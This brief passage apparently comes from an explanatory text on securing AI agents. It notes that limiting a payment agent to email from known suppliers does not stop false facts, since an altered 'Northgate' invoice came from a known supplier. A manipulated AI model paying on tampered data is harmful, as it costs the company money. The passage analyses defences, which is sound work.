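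The rule is also weaker against false facts than against planted instructions. A company that follows the first row would let its payment agent read email only from known suppliers, but the altered Northgate invoice came from one of them.
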